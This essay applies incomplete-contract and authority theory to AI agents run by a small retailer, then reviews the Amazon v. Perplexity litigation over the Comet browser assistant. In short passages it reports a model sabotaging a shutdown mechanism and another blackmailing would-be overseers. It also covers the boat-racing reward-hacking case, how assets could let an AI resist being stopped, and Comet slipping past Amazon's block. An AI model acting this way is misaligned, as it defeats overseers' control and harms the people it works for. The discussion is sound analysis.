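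This is still better evidence than the British study, because it compares ownership before and after the contract improved. It supports the theory's most basic claim, that ownership makes up for what a contract can't cover. The dispatcher's search for return loads is the sort of effort Grossman and Hart had in mind, while the driver's care of the engine is closer to Foss and Foss's example of the careless car renter.

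### Imports from a company's own factories

A company that needs parts from abroad can buy them from an independent supplier or from a foreign plant it owns. Antràs (2013), in *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, reviews research on this choice, much of which builds on his 2003 model. American customs records identify imports between related companies, which made up 48.6% of US goods imports in 2010. Even among car parts, the share in 2005 ranged from 34% for road wheels to 79% for gearboxes.

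The theory predicts that companies will own their foreign suppliers more often when headquarters' investments matter more than the supplier's. Researchers usually estimate the relative importance of headquarters' investments from how much capital, R&D or skilled labour an industry uses. Industries that use more of any of these tend to do a larger share of their trade within companies.

Nathan Nunn and Daniel Trefler made the test more precise by separating kinds of capital. A van or an ordinary building keeps most of its value if a business relationship ends, but a specialised machine may not, so only the machine should give one firm a reason to own the other. Antràs repeated their analysis and found more trade within companies in industries that spent more on equipment, and less in those that spent more on buildings and vehicles. Spending on computers had no clear association with trade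 within companies. These differences make it less likely that the result just reflects large, wealthy firms buying more of everything. But transaction-cost theory also predicts that specialised machines lead to mergers.

The two theories differ more over inputs that are hard to write into a contract. Transaction-cost theory predicts more ownership whenever contracts work badly. In property-rights theory, the prediction depends on whose inputs cause the difficulty. If they are the supplier's, the supplier needs the stronger incentive and should stay independent. Some studies that compared countries as well as products found more ownership where contracting was easier, contrary to transaction-cost theory's prediction. But researchers still lacked a good way to measure whose inputs caused the difficulty.

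Customs records also combine the decisions of many firms, and they don't show which company owns the other. Surveys of individual firms in France and Spain avoid the first problem, and they also found that companies using more capital and skilled labour buy more from their own affiliates. But Antràs judged the evidence "far from conclusive", mainly because most of the tests would have given similar results if another theory were true.

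He recommended studying a single industry during a change in technology or demand. His model for this was Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (2003), a companion study of how on-board computers affected whether businesses used their own trucks or hired a carrier.

### Control in alliances and venture capital

Researchers can sometimes read the actual contracts. The work that Hart and Holmstrom list as supporting the property-rights approach includes Daniel Elfenbein and Josh Lerner's study of alliances between internet portals and other companies, and Christopher Woodruff's research on Mexican shoemaking.

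Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found in 2003 that venture capital contracts assign residual control separately from residual income, so the two can belong to different people. The contracts also shift control according to how well the company does, giving investors more if it does badly and founders more if it does well. Unlike in the 1986 model, then, the parties don't have to settle on one owner for good.

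### Students who preferred to share

An experiment can avoid the measurement problem because the researcher sets the return on each investment. In *Fairness and the Optimal Allocation of Ownership Rights*, Fehr, Kremhelmer and Schmidt (2005) had students at the University of Munich play ten rounds in pairs, with a new anonymous partner each round. In each pair, players A and B ran an imaginary firm and could each invest between 1 and 10 units. Each unit cost the investor 12 tokens and added 22 tokens to the firm's revenue. B invested first, and A saw the amount before investing.

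If one player owned the firm, that player kept all the revenue and the other got a fixed payment. A selfish owner would invest 10 and a selfish non-owner 1, for a total gain of 110 tokens. If they owned it jointly, they split the revenue equally. Each unit of investment then cost the investor 12 tokens and returned only 11, so two selfish players would invest 1 each and gain 20 between them. The standard theory therefore predicts they will choose a single owner. If both invested 10, they would gain 200.

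In one version of the experiment, the players began as joint owners and A could offer to sell A's half to B. A kept joint ownership in 64% of 470 cases. In another version, A began as the sole owner and could give B half of the firm. A did so in 81% of 230 cases.

Pairs also earned more under joint ownership. When A kept joint ownership in the first version, B invested 7.7 units on average and A invested 6.7, and together they earned about 144 tokens. When A tried to sell, they earned only about 81, because B refused nearly a third of the offers, which left both with nothing, and because A usually invested the minimum after a sale.

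Under joint ownership, many A players matched B's investment, even though it cost them money and they would never meet B again. For each extra unit B invested, A invested about 0.9 more on average. That made it profitable for B to invest the full amount, despite the risk of meeting one of the 28% of A players who invested only 1.

Fehr and colleagues explain this with a model in which 60% of people are selfish and 40% dislike unequal outcomes. If everyone were selfish, a single owner would be best, and if everyone cared enough about fairness, ownership wouldn't matter. With a mixture, joint ownership is best because selfish B players invest in the hope of meeting a fair partner. The model correctly predicts that joint ownership does better, but it underestimates B's earnings under joint ownership, predicting about 28 tokens when B actually earned 66.

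As another part of the theory predicts, most pairs ended up with the more efficient arrangement whichever one they started from. In a third version, where joint ownership continued if B refused to buy, A tried to sell more often, but the firm still remained jointly owned in 82% of cases.

This is weaker evidence against the property-rights theory than it first appears. Owning the firm in this experiment meant receiving its revenue. Nobody had to decide on a use that the contract left open, or could threaten to withhold the firm from the other player after they had invested. The experiment therefore varied residual income more than residual control. Hart and Moore objected to joint ownership because it gives each owner a veto, but the players had no veto over each other. Hart and Moore also made an exception for investments in the firm itself rather than in the owners' own skills, and the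 players made that kind of investment. The experiment does undermine the assumption that people invest only as much as their own share of the return justifies.

### What someone choosing an owner can rely on

The field evidence supports a rough ranking. If one side's uncontractible investment clearly matters much more, giving that side control is consistent with the theory and with the British and trade data. None of these studies could settle who should have control when the two sides' investments matter about equally, and a calculation to the nearest dollar would suggest more precision than anyone has.

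The trucking study suggests reconsidering who owns the tools when a new way of checking someone's work becomes available. The case for changing ownership is strongest where the current owner's right to refuse has been causing trouble.

Splitting the proceeds can work better than the standard theory predicts if each side can see what the other has contributed. The Munich experiment does not provide similar support for granting vetoes.

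None of these studies tests the theory's claims that complementary assets do better under one owner, that an indispensable person should own the asset, or that a controlling firm overinvests. There is also little evidence on how much a bad choice of owner costs. Antràs noted that researchers had barely explored how much the choice between owning a supplier and buying from an independent one affects a company's performance. So when an asset is expensive to transfer, we can't assume that moving it to a better owner would earn the money back.

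## Who decides in practice when an AI agent does the work

In the theory, ownership gives people such as insurers and truckers a reason to invest. But an AI agent holds no title to the shop's account or money, and giving it title would not make it work harder. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) cites the lawyers Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots don't necessarily care about money and will maximise whatever people program them to maximise.

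Ownership therefore has to protect the investments of the deployer (here, the retailer), the provider and the platform. The retailer can organize its product records and learn to check the agent's work. The provider can adapt the agent to retail, and the platform can build a safe way for agents to log in. Each may hesitate to invest if another party could later shut it out or charge it more, just as the power plant's owner hesitated to build next to the mine.

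An AI agent fills gaps in its instructions as it works, and may fill most of them, even though someone else has the right to decide.

### The right to decide and the actual decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is deciding in practice, usually because one knows more. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

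In their model, a principal and a subordinate (the "agent" in economics, here a human) choose among several projects that look alike at first. Some would do serious harm, so neither person will pick one blindly. Each can put effort into investigating the projects, and learns either everything about them or nothing. The principal learns everything with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

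The principal's favourite project earns her B. The subordinate's favourite gives him a private benefit, b, such as easier work or better career prospects. If his favourite goes ahead, she gets a fraction α of B on average. If hers goes ahead, he gets a fraction β of b. When the principal has formal authority, the payoffs are:

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

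The last term in each line is the cost of investigating. If the principal knows the projects, she chooses her own favourite. If only the subordinate knows them, she approves his proposal, and if neither does, no project goes ahead.

Suppose the principal knows enough to choose with probability E = 0.1, and the subordinate with probability e = 0.9. The principal chooses in 10% of cases. The subordinate chooses in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, although the principal has the right to overrule him every time. In the other 9%, neither knows enough to act.

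The right to overrule also makes little difference here. If the subordinate had formal authority, he would choose whenever he knew the projects, and the principal would choose when only she did. The outcome could therefore change only when both know, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases. If nobody's effort changed, handing over the right would cost the principal Ee(1 − α)B per decision on average, or $18 with B at $1,000 and α at 0.8.

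A retailer with an AI agent can easily end up in the principal's position. Suppose the agent's instructions leave 200 decisions a week open, and the retailer has time to review only 20 of them properly. If the agent has enough information to act on 90% of the other 180, it decides 162, or 81% of the total. If the number of open decisions later grows to 2,000 a week and the retailer still reviews 20, the agent's share rises to about 89%, although nobody has given it more authority.

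Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal investigates for less time when the opportunity won't last long, so a wholesaler's offer that expires at midnight will get little scrutiny.

Approving proposals without checking them makes sense only if, as the model assumes, the subordinate's preferred option is on average better for the principal than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that a subordinate with formal authority might sometimes impose very bad decisions. A retailer who can't judge the triple order should therefore approve it only if they have some reason to think that the agent's orders usually make money and that they could afford the loss from a bad one.

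### Control and initiative

A principal who knows more overrules more, and this discourages the subordinate from investigating. He investigates until a slightly better chance of knowing costs as much as it brings him:

(1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

When E goes up, e goes down, so a principal can lose by being well informed. The table shows this with invented figures. Her favourite project is worth 100, α is 0.8, and the human subordinate's e is 0.9 × (1 − E). The last column assumes that e stays at 0.9 whatever the value of E. The table treats E as fixed, for example by her past experience, and leaves out the cost of investigating.

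| Chance that the principal knows (E) | Chance that the human subordinate knows (e) | Her gain with the human subordinate | Her gain if e stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 68.3 | 74.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 65.3 | 80.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.0 | 86.0 |

A principal who knows the projects 30% of the time (E = 0.3) does worse with the human subordinate than one who never knows them. She might do better by giving him formal authority. If β is 0.5, this raises e from 0.63 to about 0.77 and her gain from about 65 to 68. But if e stays at 0.9 either way, giving up authority reduces her gain from 80.4 to 75.

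This response to interference is the part of the model that assumes a human motive. The subordinate puts effort into investigating because he wants his own project approved. An AI agent doesn't normally have such a stake. How much it investigates depends on its training, the records and tools it can use, and how much computing time the deployer pays for. The model's calculation of who decides still applies, because it depends only on who has the information, but the argument for delegating to encourage initiative mostly does not.

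Aghion and Tirole's argument for overload also doesn't carry over to AI agents. They find that a firm should give a manager more subordinates than would be profitable if the subordinates' effort stayed the same, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much and the subordinates then show more initiative. Promising to spend her time on something else would not have this effect, because she could break the promise. Overloading someone who supervises AI agents reduces that person's control without making the agents show more initiative.

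Even with human subordinates, checking discourages initiative only where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement and tax evasion, where both sides know what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A ban on sharing the customer list is such a case, so a retailer can check compliance as often as it likes.

Who decides still affects the motives of people who work alongside the AI agent. A shop assistant may know which customers will return and what they might buy. If the AI agent will set the prices, the assistant has less reason to keep learning about customers.

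### Authority that the owner can take back

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a contract can give an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is impossible within a firm, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Delegation is then only a promise, which the boss will keep only while keeping it is worth more than breaking it.

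Suppose, with invented figures, that a subordinate who trusts his boss's promise not to overrule him finds improvements worth $50 a week to her. He now makes a decision that will cost her $800 more than her own choice would. If she overrules him and he never looks for improvements again, she saves $800 but loses $50 a week. Ignoring interest, she should keep her promise if she expects him to stay for more than 16 weeks. Baker and colleagues add that what the boss knows affects both the quality of the decision and her temptation to break the promise.

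A deployer can also take back any discretion it gives an AI agent. The agent has no contract to enforce, and it won't work less hard afterwards. The retailer can remove a permission tonight and restore it next week without damaging anyone's trust. So the boss's dilemma largely disappears, and keeping the right to overrule does less harm than it would with an employee. The dilemma remains between the human parties, since a provider that keeps changing the agent gives the retailer less reason to build its work around the agent.

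Taking back permission doesn't undo what the agent has already done, though. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement they call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the result at a cost, but does so only when enough is at stake. If cancelling the triple order costs $300, the retailer will cancel when a normal order would have been $2,000 better, but not when it would have been $100 better.

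The AI agent then has real authority over any decision where a mistake would cost less than $300. Forty mistakes of $100 each would cost $4,000, though none would be worth reversing on its own. This is one reason to require an agent to get approval before certain actions, even if the deployer can overrule it later.

### An instruction as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies the theory to the reward function, a rule that specifies an AI system's goals by scoring what it does. Ideally the reward function would match what people value in every situation, but designers can't foresee every situation, and neither can people writing a contract. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system earned a high score by circling the same targets without ever finishing the race.

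Most of the reasons contracts are incomplete have counterparts in AI reward design. Designers fail to think of something, or decide that covering it would take too much work. Current methods can't teach a system some of the things people value, much as courts can't verify some contract terms. Designers may also expect to revise the reward later, as contract parties expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

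Economists have studied jobs with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, leads them to neglect creative problem-solving. This work suggests that it may be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task, even if a stronger one is feasible. Telling an AI agent to "grow sales" creates the same problem, because the shop's records show sales at once but may not show lost goodwill for months. Telling the agent to reach a reasonable sales target, instead of the highest sales possible, might do less damage.

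They also discuss the economist's advice to "sell the firm to the agent" when the agent's decisions matter most. For an AI system, they interpret this as a reward that reflects the results of the whole enterprise. A system that tags photographs on a social network, for instance, might also be rewarded for the network's size and penalized for bad publicity. Such a reward may be good design, but it is closer to residual income than to residual control, because it gives the system no right to decide anything.

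#### The vase in the way

Contracts between people work partly because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on the boxes. A person with an equally brief contract would walk around the vase, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad reputation or feel guilty.

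A simple rule, such as disturbing the surroundings as little as possible, would not replace this knowledge. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. But the vase might also be sacred to those people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will have to work out the norms of a particular place, as people do, instead of relying on a fixed set of built-in values.

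Kolt describes how American law deals with gaps when one person acts for another. The agent must interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes ask for clarification. The agent also has a duty of loyalty, which forbids using a gap for personal benefit, so the principal does not have to list every possible abuse.

Loyalty is harder to secure with AI agents. Kolt sees the main risk as an agent serving the company that built it, more than enriching itself. It might, for example, use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train new models. Rewards and penalties are also a poor remedy when the agent lacks competence rather than motivation, which Kolt thinks is often the case. An agent that misjudges the wholesaler's offer because it has never seen a similar one needs better information, or someone else to decide.

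In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat it as an open question when an AI agent should fill a gap itself rather than defer to a human. In one study they describe, a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, letting the AI decide alone whenever it was confident enough came close to the best possible arrangement.

In the other study, Zhong models who should have the final say when several parties check a decision one after another. In the model, the last check should go to the party with the highest ratio of its chance of correcting an error to its chance of introducing a new one. Suppose a retailer corrects 40% of an AI agent's bad orders but spoils 10% of its good ones, a ratio of 4. A second AI system that corrects 60% and spoils 5% has a ratio of 12, so it should check after the retailer. The model covers only yes-or-no decisions with a known right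 answer, and there may not be a known right answer for the triple order.

### OpenAI's rule for gaps

Providers have begun to publish rules for what their models should do when instructions don't cover a situation. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in such situations, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

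Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the intended division of authority, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection of the spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. The model should also consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and follow relevant social and professional norms. These norms serve the same purpose as the implied term about the vase, and the approach resembles the guiding principles that two firms can agree on when they can't specify every decision.

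A model that followed these rules would consider the triple order in light of what the retailer usually buys, anything the retailer had written about cash or storage, and what would happen if the stock didn't sell. The rules still don't determine the answer, since two careful shopkeepers could look at the same facts and decide differently.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version of the Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. According to a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the update and that it is exploring new training methods.

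The arrangement divides residual control in a way that the 1986 model doesn't. The retailer owns the account and can overrule the agent, but OpenAI decides how the AI model should handle gaps in its instructions and sets limits that no customer's instruction can remove. A retailer who dislikes how the AI model fills those gaps can write more specific instructions or change provider.

### Assets in an AI system's own name

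If an AI system pursued goals of its own, assets might make it harder to stop, because they would raise its disagreement payoff.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ending an advertising campaign run by an AI system is worth 100 to a retailer. Continuing the campaign is worth 40 by the system's own goal, and money for other advertising would serve that goal equally well. If the retailer controls the accounts, it can close the campaign and keep the full 100.

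If the system held enough money and computing power to continue alone, its disagreement payoff would be 40. A deal to stop would raise the total payoff from 40 to 100. The 1986 model splits this gain of 60 equally, so the system would get 40 + 30 = 70 and the retailer would keep 30.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar argument about rewards. They suggest that people may have to "buy out" a strongly strategic AI system, one that can resist shutdown or changes to its reward, before it will accept a new goal. They add that the original reward affects the terms of the buyout and may encourage the system to strengthen its position beforehand. Extending this argument to assets seems sound, but it depends on two conditions.

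The first is that the system pursues a goal persistently enough to resist being stopped. The evidence is mixed. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which one OpenAI model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. They also cite research that found consistent preferences in language models, and later work that casts doubt on whether those preferences are stable.

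The second condition is that the assets remain useful to the agent after a break with the deployer. Money in a bank account that a court can freeze would be little help, while computing power that nobody else can switch off would be much more useful, whoever legally owned it. The argument is therefore mainly about practical control. An AI agent that holds the only working password to an account could have some of this bargaining power without owning anything.

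A better disagreement payoff encourages human investors to invest. An AI agent doesn't need that encouragement, so giving it assets would make it harder to stop and wouldn't bring that benefit. Kolt cites a related point by the philosopher Matthew Oliver, that programming an AI system to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that the law of agency tries to solve.

#### The case for giving AI systems rights

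By contrast, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems that are powerful, have goals that conflict with ours, and may be able to resist human control should have the right to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for harm. In their model, humans and such systems start in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by trying to disempower the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better in peace. With these rights, both sides could profit from trading for years, and would lose that profit by fighting.

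The disagreement-payoff argument is about what an AI system would have if cooperation with people ended, while Salib and Goldstein's is about what it would lose by ending that cooperation. Which matters more depends on the asset. A bank balance or a contract is worth something only while banks and courts cooperate, so it gives its holder a reason to keep the peace. A data centre that the system could defend and run alone would improve its position in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest for assets like bank balances and contracts, and for systems that people can't reliably stop. A retailer who can stop an agent by closing an account gains nothing by giving it assets to keep the peace.

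Hadfield and Koh mention another reason to let AI systems hold assets, which is to compensate people those systems harm. One way to make AI agents accountable is to register each with a human or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The alternative is to make the AI agent a legal person, like a corporation, so that someone could sue it and a court could seize its assets. If compensation is the only purpose, though, an insurer or a trustee could hold the money. Victims would still be paid, and the agent would have no control over the money.

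### Whether control moves towards the centre

AI may also change which people should hold control. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that many decisions should be left to the people on the spot, because a central planner can't gather what they know about their circumstances. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case because it can turn local know-how into data that someone else can own and use, and it allows the centre to process much more information.

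They connect this to the property-rights theory. If only the mine's manager knows how to run it, Hart and Moore's reasoning supports making her the owner. Once an AI system has learned enough from her work to guide a replacement, she is no longer indispensable, and the case for her ownership is weaker.

But her knowledge may depend on her continuing to look for it. In the earlier table, raising the principal's chance of knowing from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changes her gain with a human subordinate, from 68.3 to 68.0, because he investigates much less. If an AI agent investigates instead and its effort doesn't fall, her gain rises from 74.8 to 86. Central control therefore looks much better where AI can replace people's local search than where it only copies what they already know.

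People may also withhold what they know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate under the principal's authority will help her investigate only if he would gain more from her favourite project than from his own chance of finding and choosing one. A mine manager who expects the data to make her replaceable has another reason to withhold what she knows.

Hadfield and Koh expect AI to make firms larger for other reasons too. AI agents can pass information to each other almost instantly, and a firm can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. In one model they cite, falling organisational costs cause a sudden change from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. They add that opaque AI systems may be harder for humans to coordinate with, which would limit firms' growth.

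Head office may have formal authority while others make most of the real decisions. Suppose a chain replaces the managers of a hundred shops with AI agents, and head office can review one pricing decision in a hundred. If the agents have enough information to act on 90% of the decisions, they make about 89% of them, and the provider's training affects how they choose. Many other firms may use the same model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one AI agent are likely to make correlated mistakes, so an error in one chain's prices could also appear in its competitors' prices.

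## Who controls the accounts and credentials an agent uses

An AI agent told to grow a shop's sales has to work in accounts that a platform hosts, and the name on an account is a poor guide to who controls it. It is more useful to ask three questions:

1. Who can shut the AI agent out?
2. Who can change what it may do?
3. Who decides a use that nobody mentioned?

In Hart and Moore's model, the owner of an asset has the right to exclude others from using it. Whoever can change the list of permitted actions controls the specific rights, while residual control is the right to decide everything else.

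Suppose that at three in the morning the advertising service offers better results in exchange for the customer list. Whether the AI agent can export the list depends largely on how it logged in.

### Passwords, tokens and separate identities

The retailer can give the AI agent the shop's password, or let it work in a browser that is already logged in. The agent can then do almost anything the retailer can, including export the list, and the retailer will find out later, if at all. The agent may also be able to change the password. The retailer can shut it out by changing the password first, but this also locks out the staff and any other program that uses the old one. The platform may not know that an AI agent is using the account.

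A token is a credential that a platform issues to one piece of software for certain actions only. Zhang and Xu mention OAuth, a technical standard for granting limited access that the account holder can later cancel. If the token covers only reading orders and changing prices, the export fails, and the retailer can decide in the morning whether to allow it. But the platform decides which permissions to offer, so a retailer who is offered only full access or none can't choose anything in between. A token also leaves open how the AI agent uses each permission. For example, permission to change prices may well let the agent halve every price in the shop.

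With a separate identity, the AI agent has its own login, as a new employee would. The account's records show which actions the AI agent took, and the retailer can suspend that login without disturbing anyone else. The platform can also recognise the AI agent and so slow it down, charge for it or refuse it.

| Credential | Who can shut the AI agent out | Who can change what it may do | Who decides about the customer list |
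|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | The retailer, and the platform if it detects the AI agent | Hardly anyone, because the password opens everything | The AI agent, until someone notices |
| Limited token | The retailer or the platform | The retailer, from the platform's menu | The retailer, if the token doesn't cover exports |
| Separate identity | The retailer or the platform | The retailer, from the platform's menu | The retailer, if the AI agent's permissions don't cover exports |

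The provider can stop the AI agent by switching off the service, and can change the agent's behavior by updating the model, whichever credential the agent uses.

A platform can also ask AI agents to identify themselves when they use a customer's login. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require every AI agent to include its name in a line of text sent with each request to the site. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) points out that software can forge this line, and the internet company Cloudflare is promoting a cryptographic signature as a more reliable alternative. Either method helps a platform stop dangerous agents, as well as those that only threaten its business.

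### Amazon's objection to Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can find and buy products on Amazon for the user. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, traces the companies' dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. The customers had so little control that they depended on Perplexity even to return a product, which Kaba expected to cause difficulties. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop making purchases this way and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

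Comet works in the customer's own account instead. Amazon noticed Comet in August 2025 and objected that it was presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon had the right under its terms to exclude Comet, but for the time being it couldn't do so.

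Some of Amazon's objections concern security. Kaba cites reports that criminals could trick Comet into giving away users' data, and argues that Amazon can't manage such risks if it can't tell which visitors are AI agents. He also complains that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add a purchase to a delivery already on its way.

Kaba adds that Amazon has spent billions of dollars developing its store. This is close to a property-rights argument, since a platform that can't control how others use what it builds may build less. But Amazon also earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and an AI agent can buy a product without showing the user any sponsored listings. Perplexity argues that an AI agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Perplexity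 also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and show people advertisements, according to Law360. Both companies may be right, because a ban on undeclared AI agents would protect Amazon's customers as well as its advertising income.

### What the courts decided

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization.

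On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction ordering Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. She found the question close, according to Wilson Sonsini, but thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorized the assistant, even if its customers had.

An earlier case seemed to support her. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords, as Mondaq explains. Perplexity appealed to the same court, which soon paused the injunction until it could rule.

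The judges then had to decide who was entering Amazon's computers. At the hearing, one judge suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. He added that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report reposted by Stockopedia.

On 4 August 2026, the court rejected that analogy and lifted the injunction. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer. The court took "whoever" to mean a person and considered the assistant a tool, so it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's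 computers. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

The judges were also concerned that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals just for using an AI-assisted browser. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract, because it was mostly claims that the assistant might not pick the best product or price.

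The court ruled only on who will probably win under the two anti-hacking laws, given the evidence so far. It declined to say whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and it noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Cooley warns that AI agents that don't go through the user's computer carry more legal risk. The retailer's agent may well run overnight on the provider's own servers, and the ruling doesn't clearly protect a provider that operates this way.

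Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court let the ruling stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the lower court. On 21 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation is about how those servers communicate with Amazon, it challenges the fact the ruling depends on.

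### What Amazon still controls

Amazon had by then also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta. Amazon can keep blocking agents because the ruling doesn't require it to admit anyone. Its Conditions of Use allow it to limit any AI agent "at our sole discretion", including by technical measures. An agent must leave when asked, and may not imitate human typing or get around a block. Amazon may also close accounts, cancel orders and change its terms at any time.

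The provider reserves all rights that the terms don't expressly grant. Grossman and Hart described residual control in nearly the same words. The customer accepts responsibility for everything done under the account's password.

Amazon, the user and Perplexity can each shut Comet's assistant out, though Amazon has to detect it first. Perplexity can also change what the assistant does, because its servers send the instructions. Amazon's terms let Amazon decide on any use of the site that they don't mention. The Ninth Circuit has, at least for now, taken away one means of enforcing that decision against Perplexity, but it left the decision with Amazon.

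The ruling may have increased users' own legal risk. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against them, since they are the ones who access the site. Contract claims can succeed. Ropes & Gray note that the Ninth Circuit ruled against LinkedIn's attempt to use the anti-hacking law against hiQ, which was collecting LinkedIn's public data, but LinkedIn later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. If Amazon pursued one of its customers, there might be no public ruling, because since 14 August 2026 its terms have required individual arbitration for nearly all such disputes, and one customer's result sets no precedent for others.

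A retailer who sells on Amazon should also check the separate seller agreement. PPC Land reports that the agreement has required software acting for sellers to identify itself since March 2026.

### A right to delegate

Courts have applied two particular laws to the question of who may enter a website. Zhang and Xu model who ought to decide whether an AI agent may enter. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what the account holder could already do by hand. This right gives the software no additional powers and its provider no independent claim to enter. The account holder can revoke the delegation at any time and remains the party who deals with the platform.

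In the model, the user, the provider and the platform each invest in the relationship before they bargain. If all three cooperate, they produce

V = B × i_U^α_U × i_A^α_A × i_P^α_P

where the i terms are the investments of the user, the provider and the platform, and each α shows how much that party's investment matters. B sets the scale. The AI agent may also cause harm, for instance through fraud, lost privacy or an overloaded site. The expected harm is

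K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁ i_A)

where ρ₀ is the harm if the provider invests nothing and ρ₁ is how effectively its investment reduces it.

Who has control affects only what the user and the provider could achieve without the platform's cooperation. If the platform has control, the user and the provider can achieve nothing because it can block the AI agent, whereas if the user has control, they can still achieve something, though less than with the platform's help.

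The three divide the total by the Shapley value. Write G for V − K, and UA, UP and AP for what each pair could produce, with A standing for the provider. The shares are then:

- User: (2G + UA + UP − 2AP) / 6
- Provider: (2G + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6
- Platform: (2G + UP + AP − 2UA) / 6

In an invented example, the user, the provider and the platform together produce a value of 120 after subtracting harm. The user and the platform could produce 60 without the AI agent, because the user can shop by hand. The provider and the platform could produce 30 without this user's effort, perhaps through an assistant built into the site. The user and the provider could produce 24 without the platform's cooperation, unless the platform has a veto.

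| Who has control | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 40 | 25 | 55 |
| User | 44 | 29 | 47 |

#### Why a veto discourages investment

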